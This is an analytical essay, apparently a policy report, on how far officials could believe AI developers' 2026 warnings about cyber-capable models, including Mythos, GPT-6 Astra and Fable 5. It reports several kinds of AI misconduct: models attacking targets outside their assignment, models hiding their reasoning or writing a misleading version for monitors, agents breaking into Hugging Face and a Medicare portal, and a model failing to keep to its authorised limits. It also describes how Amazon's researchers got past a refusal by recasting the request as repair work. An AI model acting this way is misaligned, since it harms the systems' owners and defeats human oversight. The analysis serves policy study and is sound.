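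Practical steps were slower. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, though some other agencies were using it. CISA got access in June, but the White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model, a US official told Defense One (2026). The Federal Reserve still had no access three months after its meeting with the banks, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), although JPMorganChase, a bank it supervises, had been a Glasswing partner from the first day. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies in early May and a House committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

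None of these delays looks much like disbelief. Axios calls the subject a "hot potato" for officials because of the fight between Anthropic and the administration, which alone could have slowed an agency that fully believed the warning.

As the warning spread, it also began to look better supported than it was. On April 28 California's emergency-services office issued a bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). The bulletin takes part of its description from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner that was repeating what Anthropic had said. A county official who heard about Mythos from the Treasury, a security company and her state might have thought three sources agreed, when all of them could have been passing on Anthropic's account.

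### What Anthropic gave up, and the marketing objection

Anthropic said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a dozen or so launch partners and over 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use costs Anthropic less than its list price, and once the credits ran out the partners would pay $25 to $125 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). So Anthropic gave up sales to the public while getting some of the world's largest software companies used to its best model.

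It is also unclear how freely Anthropic chose to delay the public release. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, but Hassett listed the delay, which was to last until officials had sorted everything out, among the steps that "we" were taking. Both accounts could be partly right if the company had decided to wait and officials then asked it not to change its mind. If the government asked for the delay, it would be evidence of what officials thought, as with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6.

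Sceptics took the affair for marketing, as Reason did in the article discussed earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies the same idea to system cards, arguing that companies publish them voluntarily and that a frightening one may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". Its example is an unsettling story about GPT-4 that OpenAI told without mentioning the prompts and human interventions behind it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a related argument, that AI executives' talk of danger helps to hold off regulation. If Anthropic wanted that, it failed, since the government restricted its Fable 5 two months later.

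One objection specific to Mythos is that Anthropic's announcement counts the flaws the model found but gives no false-positive rate, the share of its reports that were wrong. "Thousands" of flaws means much less if a human expert had to discard ten reports for each good one. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives a later figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws in Project Glasswing's first month, which has the same weakness. Still, false positives matter more to defenders, who have to read every report, than to an attacker, who can try each lead and drop the ones that fail, so a high rate would make the model a worse product without making it much safer.

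Anthropic also sold shares to the public later in 2026, and a company that expects to do so gains if investors think it is far ahead. This matches the earlier two-audience example in which a public warning is weak evidence and a private one is more honest. Anthropic's private briefings to officials before the launch are therefore some evidence, although the officials knew that a public announcement would follow.

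The third complaint was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone, so it could not have made the sales it appeared to give up. If so, the apparent sacrifice is weak evidence, as in the earlier example of developers short of computing power. But a shortage would also be some evidence against the marketing theory, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and could have sold that capacity to other customers instead. An outsider would need the company's capacity figures to judge which effect was larger.

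All these objections concern Anthropic's motives, or how much evidence it chose to show. A company can profit from a warning that is true.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and published results within about a week of the announcement. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a real advance and where the risk lay, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had run its hacking tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older ones on the same tasks.

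The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

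With ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent, so the averages are a better guide to how large the advance was. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, and that it was not yet known how well it would do against well-defended ones.

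The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the results back up Anthropic's claims. That seems right, but UK AISI built its own targets and did not check the thousands of flaws in real software. The better evidence for those flaws is that the software's maintainers fixed the ones Anthropic had described.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested by the institute in May, finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute had also tested by then, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both companies' models had "substantially exceeded" the institute's forecast. That forecast,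 made in February, already put the doubling time for AI hacking skills at 4.7 months.

A competitor came close within weeks, which supports Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon be able to do the same, the part of its warning that was easiest to dismiss as a boast. It also means that Anthropic could not have protected anyone for long by withholding its own model, and that the main benefit of doing so was extra time for repairs.

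### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the top level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

Such a statement carries little information if a developer can repeat it indefinitely. OpenAI replaced it with a plain claim after 25 days. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. The claim rested on OpenAI's own assessment, but anyone who doubted it had another reason to worry, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

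The Preparedness Framework works as a tied-hands commitment, because calling a model Critical obliges OpenAI to restrict it. The label therefore has greater consequences for the company than the same word would in an interview. But OpenAI wrote the framework and decides what the restrictions are. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On September 3 it began to roll out a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. This preserved most of the model's commercial value. Anthropic had given up more in April, when it withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public.

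UK AISI's results followed on September 28. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

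These results support OpenAI's warning, but in an unexpected way. OpenAI had warned that the model could help someone who wanted to attack a system, whereas UK AISI found that it might carry out an attack that nobody wanted. The word "Critical" does not obviously cover this second danger, and an official who had fully believed the August notice could still have been unprepared for it. Because the filters were off, the figure describes the underlying model, not the product that customers use.

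On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of everything the two companies gave up in 2026, this is probably the hardest to explain as promotion. OpenAI gave up a whole release, not just a feature, and the news came out through a newspaper, whereas a company that wanted credit would normally have announced the decision itself.

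OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is a credible warning by Spence's logic, because a developer that knew its model was safe would be very unlikely to shelve it. The decision still isn't proof of danger. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and investigations if another model misbehaved, so it had reason to shelve even a model it thought was probably safe. It also lost less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale.

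### The three cases side by side

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | People could use it to produce deceptive text at scale | It finds and exploits software flaws better than almost anyone | It may have reached, and later has reached, the top level of cyber risk |
| **Evidence at the time** | Hand-picked samples, benchmark scores | Fixed flaws, hashes of others, a long system card | OpenAI's assessment under its own framework |
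| **What the developer gave up** | Goodwill among researchers | Sales to the public, free use, donations | Some internal work, wide sale of the hacking abilities |
| **Was it true?** | Possible in principle, with little sign of it in practice | Yes for weakly defended systems, unknown for others | Tests found a related danger that the notice had not described |
| **Did receivers believe it?** | Many researchers did not | Even hostile officials seem to have accepted the capability | Hard to tell from public evidence |
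| **Did they act?** | Hardly | Quick meetings, slow access | UK AISI tested it, and OpenAI imposed the limits itself |

Outsiders' access to the model seems to explain the difference between the GPT-2 and Mythos rows better than the developer's sacrifice does. Skilled outsiders could examine Mythos Preview from the start, while GPT-2's critics spent months arguing about a model they had not used. The sacrifice is a weak explanation because Bessent and Powell met the banks before anyone could have worked out what Anthropic was giving up for Glasswing. But hacking is also easier to test than propaganda, and seven years of progress had made any claim about AI less surprising. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

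### When the staff give the warning

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources informed the report. They said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

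OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. In Mills's account of the replies, neither company denied what the sources said about the models.

Two members of Congress took the report seriously. Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz thought it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, introduced the same report as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Critics evidently suspect employees' warnings of being marketing, as they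 do companies' warnings.

Self-interest explains the employees' warnings less well. A company can win customers or favourable rules by warning, but an engineer who tells a reporter that her employer's best models may never be fit to sell risks her job and probably the value of her shares. IBTimes relays a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the day Axios published its story. The fall may have had other causes (Casar mentioned big news from Nvidia the day before), but it doesn't support the idea that investors reward this kind of warning.

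Staff are less credible in other ways. Officials cannot check an anonymous source's track record, and nobody will hold it against the source if the warning turns out to be wrong. These sources are also a selected group, since the two companies employ thousands of people and those who think everything is under control have little reason to talk to a reporter. Mills describes her sources as familiar with the internal debates and places some of them outside the companies.

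Two dozen people can all be mistaken if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose each source is 1.5 times as likely to speak up if the models are out of control as if they are not. If all 24 reached their views independently, an official should multiply the odds of danger by nearly 17,000. If they all relied on the same few internal test results, the official should multiply the odds by only 1.5. People who share an office, a chat system and a professional culture are likely to be closer to the second case, although having sources at two competing companies makes the warnings more independent.

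An official also needs to separate the sources' claims about the models from their claims about their managers. Staff and employers mostly agree in public about the danger of the models. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment research, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", and OpenAI's chief executive praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. The anonymous sources add some detail to what these named people had already said. They also fear that executives will choose profit over safety and have lost touch with how severe the risks are. No company would say that about itself, so if it is true, officials can hear it only from the staff. Employees see how their managers behave when a safety test delays a launch, so their claims about that behavior deserve more belief than their employers' assurances.

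The employees who made anonymous statements have so far shown less evidence for their technical claims than Anthropic did in April. Some evidence of the models' power can be checked by outsiders. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and other mathematicians can examine it. Checking a claim that a model deceived its monitors requires the test records or the model itself, which outsiders do not have. An employee who could get either one to a government laboratory without losing her job would do more for her cause than another two dozen anonymous statements.

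## Amazon's warning about Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026

The warnings in the previous section came from companies, or their staff, about models they had built. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a model built by its partner Anthropic.

Much of this account relies on anonymous sources close to the companies and the government, who spoke to Axios and to Herrera and Nolan. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's own chronology. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the end of the restrictions. Times in the table are Eastern.

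| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 9 | Anthropic tells the government several times that Fable 5 is coming, and officials do not object | An unnamed source close to Anthropic, in Axios |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners | Anthropic |
| By June 11 | Amazon's researchers get past a safeguard and tell Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan, without a named source |
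| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
| June 11 to 12 | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
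| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order reaches Anthropic | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and Lutnick |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

These accounts conflict in places. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came with no earlier sign of concern. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* ties the 90-minute deadline to the written order, not the phone call. TechSpot writes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 without briefing the government. That contradicts both the source who described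 several notices and Anthropic's statement that the US government and UK AISI helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. If Anthropic is right, officials had a chance to look for weaknesses before the public release.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but cooperated when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

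A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic later confirmed that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon had shown that Fable 5 would do something its safeguards were supposed to stop, but by Moussouris's description it had not shown that the model would find unknown flaws in real software, the ability that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

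### Why officials believed Amazon so quickly

Amazon appeared to be warning against its own interest. GeekWire reports that Amazon had a stake in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic also trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An official could reasonably think Amazon would not cause Anthropic trouble over a trivial finding.

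A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one in ten jailbreaks found by outside testers is serious, and testers always report the serious ones. A rival that wants to hurt the developer also reports half of the minor ones, so about 18 percent of its reports concern a serious jailbreak. An investor with money at stake reports only one in ten minor ones, so about 53 percent of its reports concern a serious jailbreak. An official should therefore be almost three times as worried by a report from the investor as by one from the rival.

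This reasoning works only if the investor expects to lose something by reporting. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. If he thought officials would quietly ask Anthropic for a fix, Amazon had very little to lose from the call. According to the same account, he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. He may have meant Anthropic's model as an example of a general problem, and officials then acted on the example.

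Amazon also had reasons to speak up. It sells cloud services to government agencies, which would have been furious if hackers had later used a weakness that Amazon knew about and kept quiet. TechSpot describes Amazon as Anthropic's competitor in AI as well as its investor. These motives don't suggest that Amazon lied, but they make its financial stake weaker evidence than it first seems, because staying silent would also have carried risks for Amazon.

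It is also unclear whether officials had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. A Politico source said they had, while Herrera and Nolan's sources describe a chance remark on a call about another subject, after which officials encouraged Jassy to speak to Bessent. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for feedback after the remark. But the sources for the chance remark are familiar with Amazon, and their account would do the least damage to its relationship with Anthropic.

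If officials had asked Amazon to report whatever it found, they could infer almost nothing from its investment about how serious the finding was. In the example, Amazon would then also report every minor jailbreak, and only 10 percent of its reports would concern a serious one. An official who had made the request should have known this, even if outsiders did not.

Amazon could also show its evidence. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to persuade officials because they felt they had "proof". The officials did have proof that a jailbreak existed, but Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that some narrow jailbreaks would get through, as they do with every model. Suppose that skilled testers find a minor jailbreak within days every time if a model's safeguards are weak, and 90 percent of the time if they are strong. An official who saw a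 5 percent chance that the safeguards were weak should then raise that estimate to only 5.5 percent when testers find a jailbreak. She would learn far more by asking whether the technique produces anything that other models don't.

The calls from other companies are hard to assess because nobody has published what the callers said or who they were. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. On June 12, Anthropic believed that officials had received only one technique. If the other companies had only heard about Amazon's finding, their calls added no evidence. Some of the companies may have been Anthropic's competitors.

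Officials already distrusted Anthropic, partly because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

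Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes from the Post's report that the order was ready before Fable 5 came out and that Amazon's finding was the last straw. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Amazon's call looks less important if the order was coming anyway, so confirmation from a newspaper Bezos doesn't own would be useful.

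Distrust made officials readier to act and less willing to believe Anthropic's denials. It did not make the jailbreak any more dangerous.

Officials may have believed Amazon mainly because of Anthropic's own warning in April. Many had already accepted that Mythos was dangerous, and Fable 5 was the same kind of model with safeguards added. Amazon therefore only had to persuade them that the safeguards did not fully work. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

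Officials may also have had secret evidence about Mythos. TechSpot, citing The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the NSA's director as saying on June 11 that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. No government agency has confirmed this. Even if true, the report is about Mythos without Fable 5's safeguards. It helps show how much harm could follow if those safeguards failed completely, but not whether Amazon had found such a failure.

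### What Anthropic refused to do

David Sacks, who by then co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. When Amodei declined, Sacks wrote, officials "reluctantly" issued the order. He thought Anthropic was inconsistent in calling the jailbreak minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so his account is second-hand.

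Other officials described the order as a last resort. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the request seriously enough. Several of the article's sources add that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. Officials who had given Anthropic that notice would have taken a refusal ten days later as a sign that the voluntary system did not work.

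Anthropic said that officials demanded a drastic step without explaining why. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that no tester had yet found a universal one.

Both sides say that a jailbreak existed, and neither disputes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model or that Anthropic kept it online because it considered the finding minor. Sacks's phrase "fix or withdraw" makes the choice sound easier than it was. Anthropic needed until the end of June to produce a repair that satisfied the government, so if it really had 90 minutes on June 12, withdrawal was the only option that afternoon.

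Anthropic's denial also gave officials little reason to change their minds, because any developer that wanted to keep selling a model would call a jailbreak minor, whether or not it was. Officials needed someone they trusted to enter Amazon's prompts into a few older models and compare the answers.

Anthropic instead sent the report to Moussouris. She had good credentials, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). But Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs vouched for her analysis, but this did not help, because Trump had fired him as head of CISA after he contradicted Trump's claims of election fraud. Even a correct analysis might not have persuaded officials who already saw her as an opponent.

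### What the later tests found

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reports that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5, among them its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws. Anthropic tried eight other models on that flaw, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, produced the same demonstration.

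Anthropic, the company under suspicion, ran these tests itself, so the results deserve some caution. But its claims are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Amazon and the government both had the report, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed if either had found that the older models failed.

Two outside experts who said they had read the research agreed that it was minor. Moussouris thinks defenders need models to behave this way, and told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the order rested on "a misread of the research paper". Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote that there were "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" to justify such a reaction, according to TechSpot.

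Stamos also organised an open letter against the order, which about 100 security professionals signed. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than that many signatures would normally be, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. It also defends Anthropic's product by disputing the company's own warning about it. The letter says that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model.

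Anthropic seems to have described the finding a little too favorably. It wrote that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". But in the list of uses it published after the model's return, Anthropic classified developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The demonstration was harmless in that other models could produce it, but the safeguard still failed.

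CAISI is the government body best placed to settle the matter, but its view is public only through Anthropic. The company writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI probably did say something like this, because Anthropic needed the agency's goodwill and would have taken a considerable risk by misquoting it. The sentence could still leave out reservations, and it doesn't give CAISI's opinion of Amazon's finding. CAISI was also unlikely to publish its own account, because officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

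CNAS also reports, citing the document Anthropic published with Fable 5, that UK AISI built a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges in hours, and extended it in days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider this jailbreak universal, since it still said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the jailbreak shows that a determined expert team could get further with Fable 5 than Amazon's report suggests.

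### Whether it was a false alarm

Amazon's finding was true, because its researchers did get past a safeguard. Nobody has published Jassy's exact words to Bessent, but if he said the jailbreak gave attackers something new, that part appears to have been a false alarm. Present evidence suggests that officials took a minor finding for a serious one.

The order could still have been a sensible precaution when officials issued it. The Center for AI Safety makes a good argument that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too risky for public release, so Fable 5 would carry much the same risk if its safeguards were easy to get around. On June 12, officials could not be certain that Amazon's technique did no more than the report described.

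Suppose each day offline does 1 unit of harm, and each day online does 20 if the safeguards really let users get at Mythos's capabilities. If an official puts the chance of that at 10 percent after Amazon's call, the expected harm of a day online is 2 units, so she should take the model down. The next day her staff try the same prompts on older models and get the same answers, and her estimate falls to 1 percent. The expected harm of a day online is now 0.2 units, so she should put the model back.

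On these numbers, the government would have been right to act on June 12 and wrong to keep the controls until June 30. To defend the full 18 days at a 1 percent risk, an official would have to think that a leak does more than 100 times as much harm per day as a shutdown. Some officials may have thought so. Others may have wanted to punish Anthropic, in which case the later tests would not have changed their minds. About a week after the order, and more than a week before the controls ended, President Trump told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, adding "but a week ago, maybe", according to TechSpot.

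The government did get a repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers, and it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, so for this task the repair seems mostly to have changed which model answers.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this hurts organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can switch to foreign models. She adds that other American developers now feel pressure to install equally sensitive safeguards. In her first article, she had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the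 behaviour without weakening the model for defence. The 99 percent figure suggests that she was wrong to doubt that Anthropic could block the technique, but she was probably right that blocking it would hurt defenders.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no common standard for a serious jailbreak, so one side could call the finding a national threat and the other trivial. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

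An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. She can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, but she cannot lower it. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, she records CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

The right-hand column below illustrates how the draft might apply to Amazon's finding, based on the published descriptions. Neither Anthropic nor the government has released an official score.

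| Axis | What the assessor asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | Fairly low: several flaws in several programs, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns it into an attack? | Low: the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
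| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | High: it used ordinary language, and the press has described it |

The result is CJS-0, and the last three rows don't affect it. If an official gave the jailbreak a low score for capability gain instead of zero, all three would count, and the high score for discoverability would raise the total. The dispute would then depend entirely on whether the capability gain score is zero, which a laboratory can test.

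Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

That is a reasonable way to measure the harm from one more jailbreak. But if several developers release models that help attackers, each can score zero by pointing to the others, even though attackers are much better off than before. A government that cares about the total risk would also need to watch the baseline. The companies writing the scale also have a conflict of interest, since they sell the models that will be scored on it.

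The scale also doesn't account for the possibility, which may well have worried officials, that a small failure is the first sign of a larger one. CNAS's own proposal, published four days before the controls ended, partly covers this. Much like Anthropic's scale, it would grade a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could use it. It adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and in long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, so the developer would no longer do the scoring.

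If a shared scale had existed in June, Amazon could have attached a score to its report, or at least said which axis worried it. Officials would have had a reason to run the comparison with older models on the first evening. Anthropic could have disputed that score instead of asking officials to trust its judgement. The scale would not have addressed the Korean company, the Pentagon dispute or the NSA's reported wish for controls. If those were the real reasons for the order, a score of zero might only have delayed it by a few days.

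### What developers may learn from the order

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government that for models that clearly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give designated agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It also promised to tell officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and share its reports on hostile users with them before publication. Its other commitments were dedicated research teams, computing power for government tests, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

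If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials will hear about the next jailbreak from Anthropic as well as from its partners, and will be able to check what they are told. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and the announcement mentions no penalty for failing to report them. The company has other reasons to comply. Bove notes that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that officials will switch its models off again, could obstruct its plan to sell shares. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", so the threat of another shutdown might weaken if a court examined it.

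Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could instead discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reports. The case gives developers some reason for caution, since Anthropic's several notices of the release did not protect the company, and its warning about Mythos made Amazon's finding look worse. The Decoder reports that some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its technology was. A rival that had said less about its model's hacking abilities might have suffered less from the same jailbreak.

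Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, as security researchers normally want testers to do. After seeing what followed, developers may be slower to give outside testers early access, or may ask them to promise not to call the government. Either change would deprive officials of some of their best-informed sources.

There is little sign so far that developers have stopped giving public warnings. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra less than two months after Fable 5 went offline. But OpenAI may have been more confident than Anthropic in its relations with the administration, and it had to explain its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Murphy's worry also applies mainly to private conversations, where a developer could withhold its doubts about a model without anyone outside the company noticing.

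## Notices of incidents: how soon they came and how they were received

A company that reports an incident is usually admitting a failure, unlike one that warns about a coming model. In the 2026 cases below, officials and reporters asked how long the companies had known and what they had left out, and hardly anyone suspected them of boasting.

The table gives the dates of four incidents. A dash means that no date is known.

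| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Developer told a government | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use Anthropic's Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | Within about ten days | November 13, 2025 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13, 2026 | July 20 | July 20 | — | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
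| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | July 24 | July 27 | — | July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 (June 18 in the US) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | September 24, by the prime minister |

Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three break-ins but only three days to start telling the victims. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the Medicare break-in and at least four more weeks to report it.

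A company that is slow to discover an incident probably monitors its agents badly, so even an honest notice from it may be incomplete because it may have missed other incidents. If the company knew about the incident and chose to delay reporting it, an official may reasonably wonder what else it is withholding.

### The espionage report of November 2025

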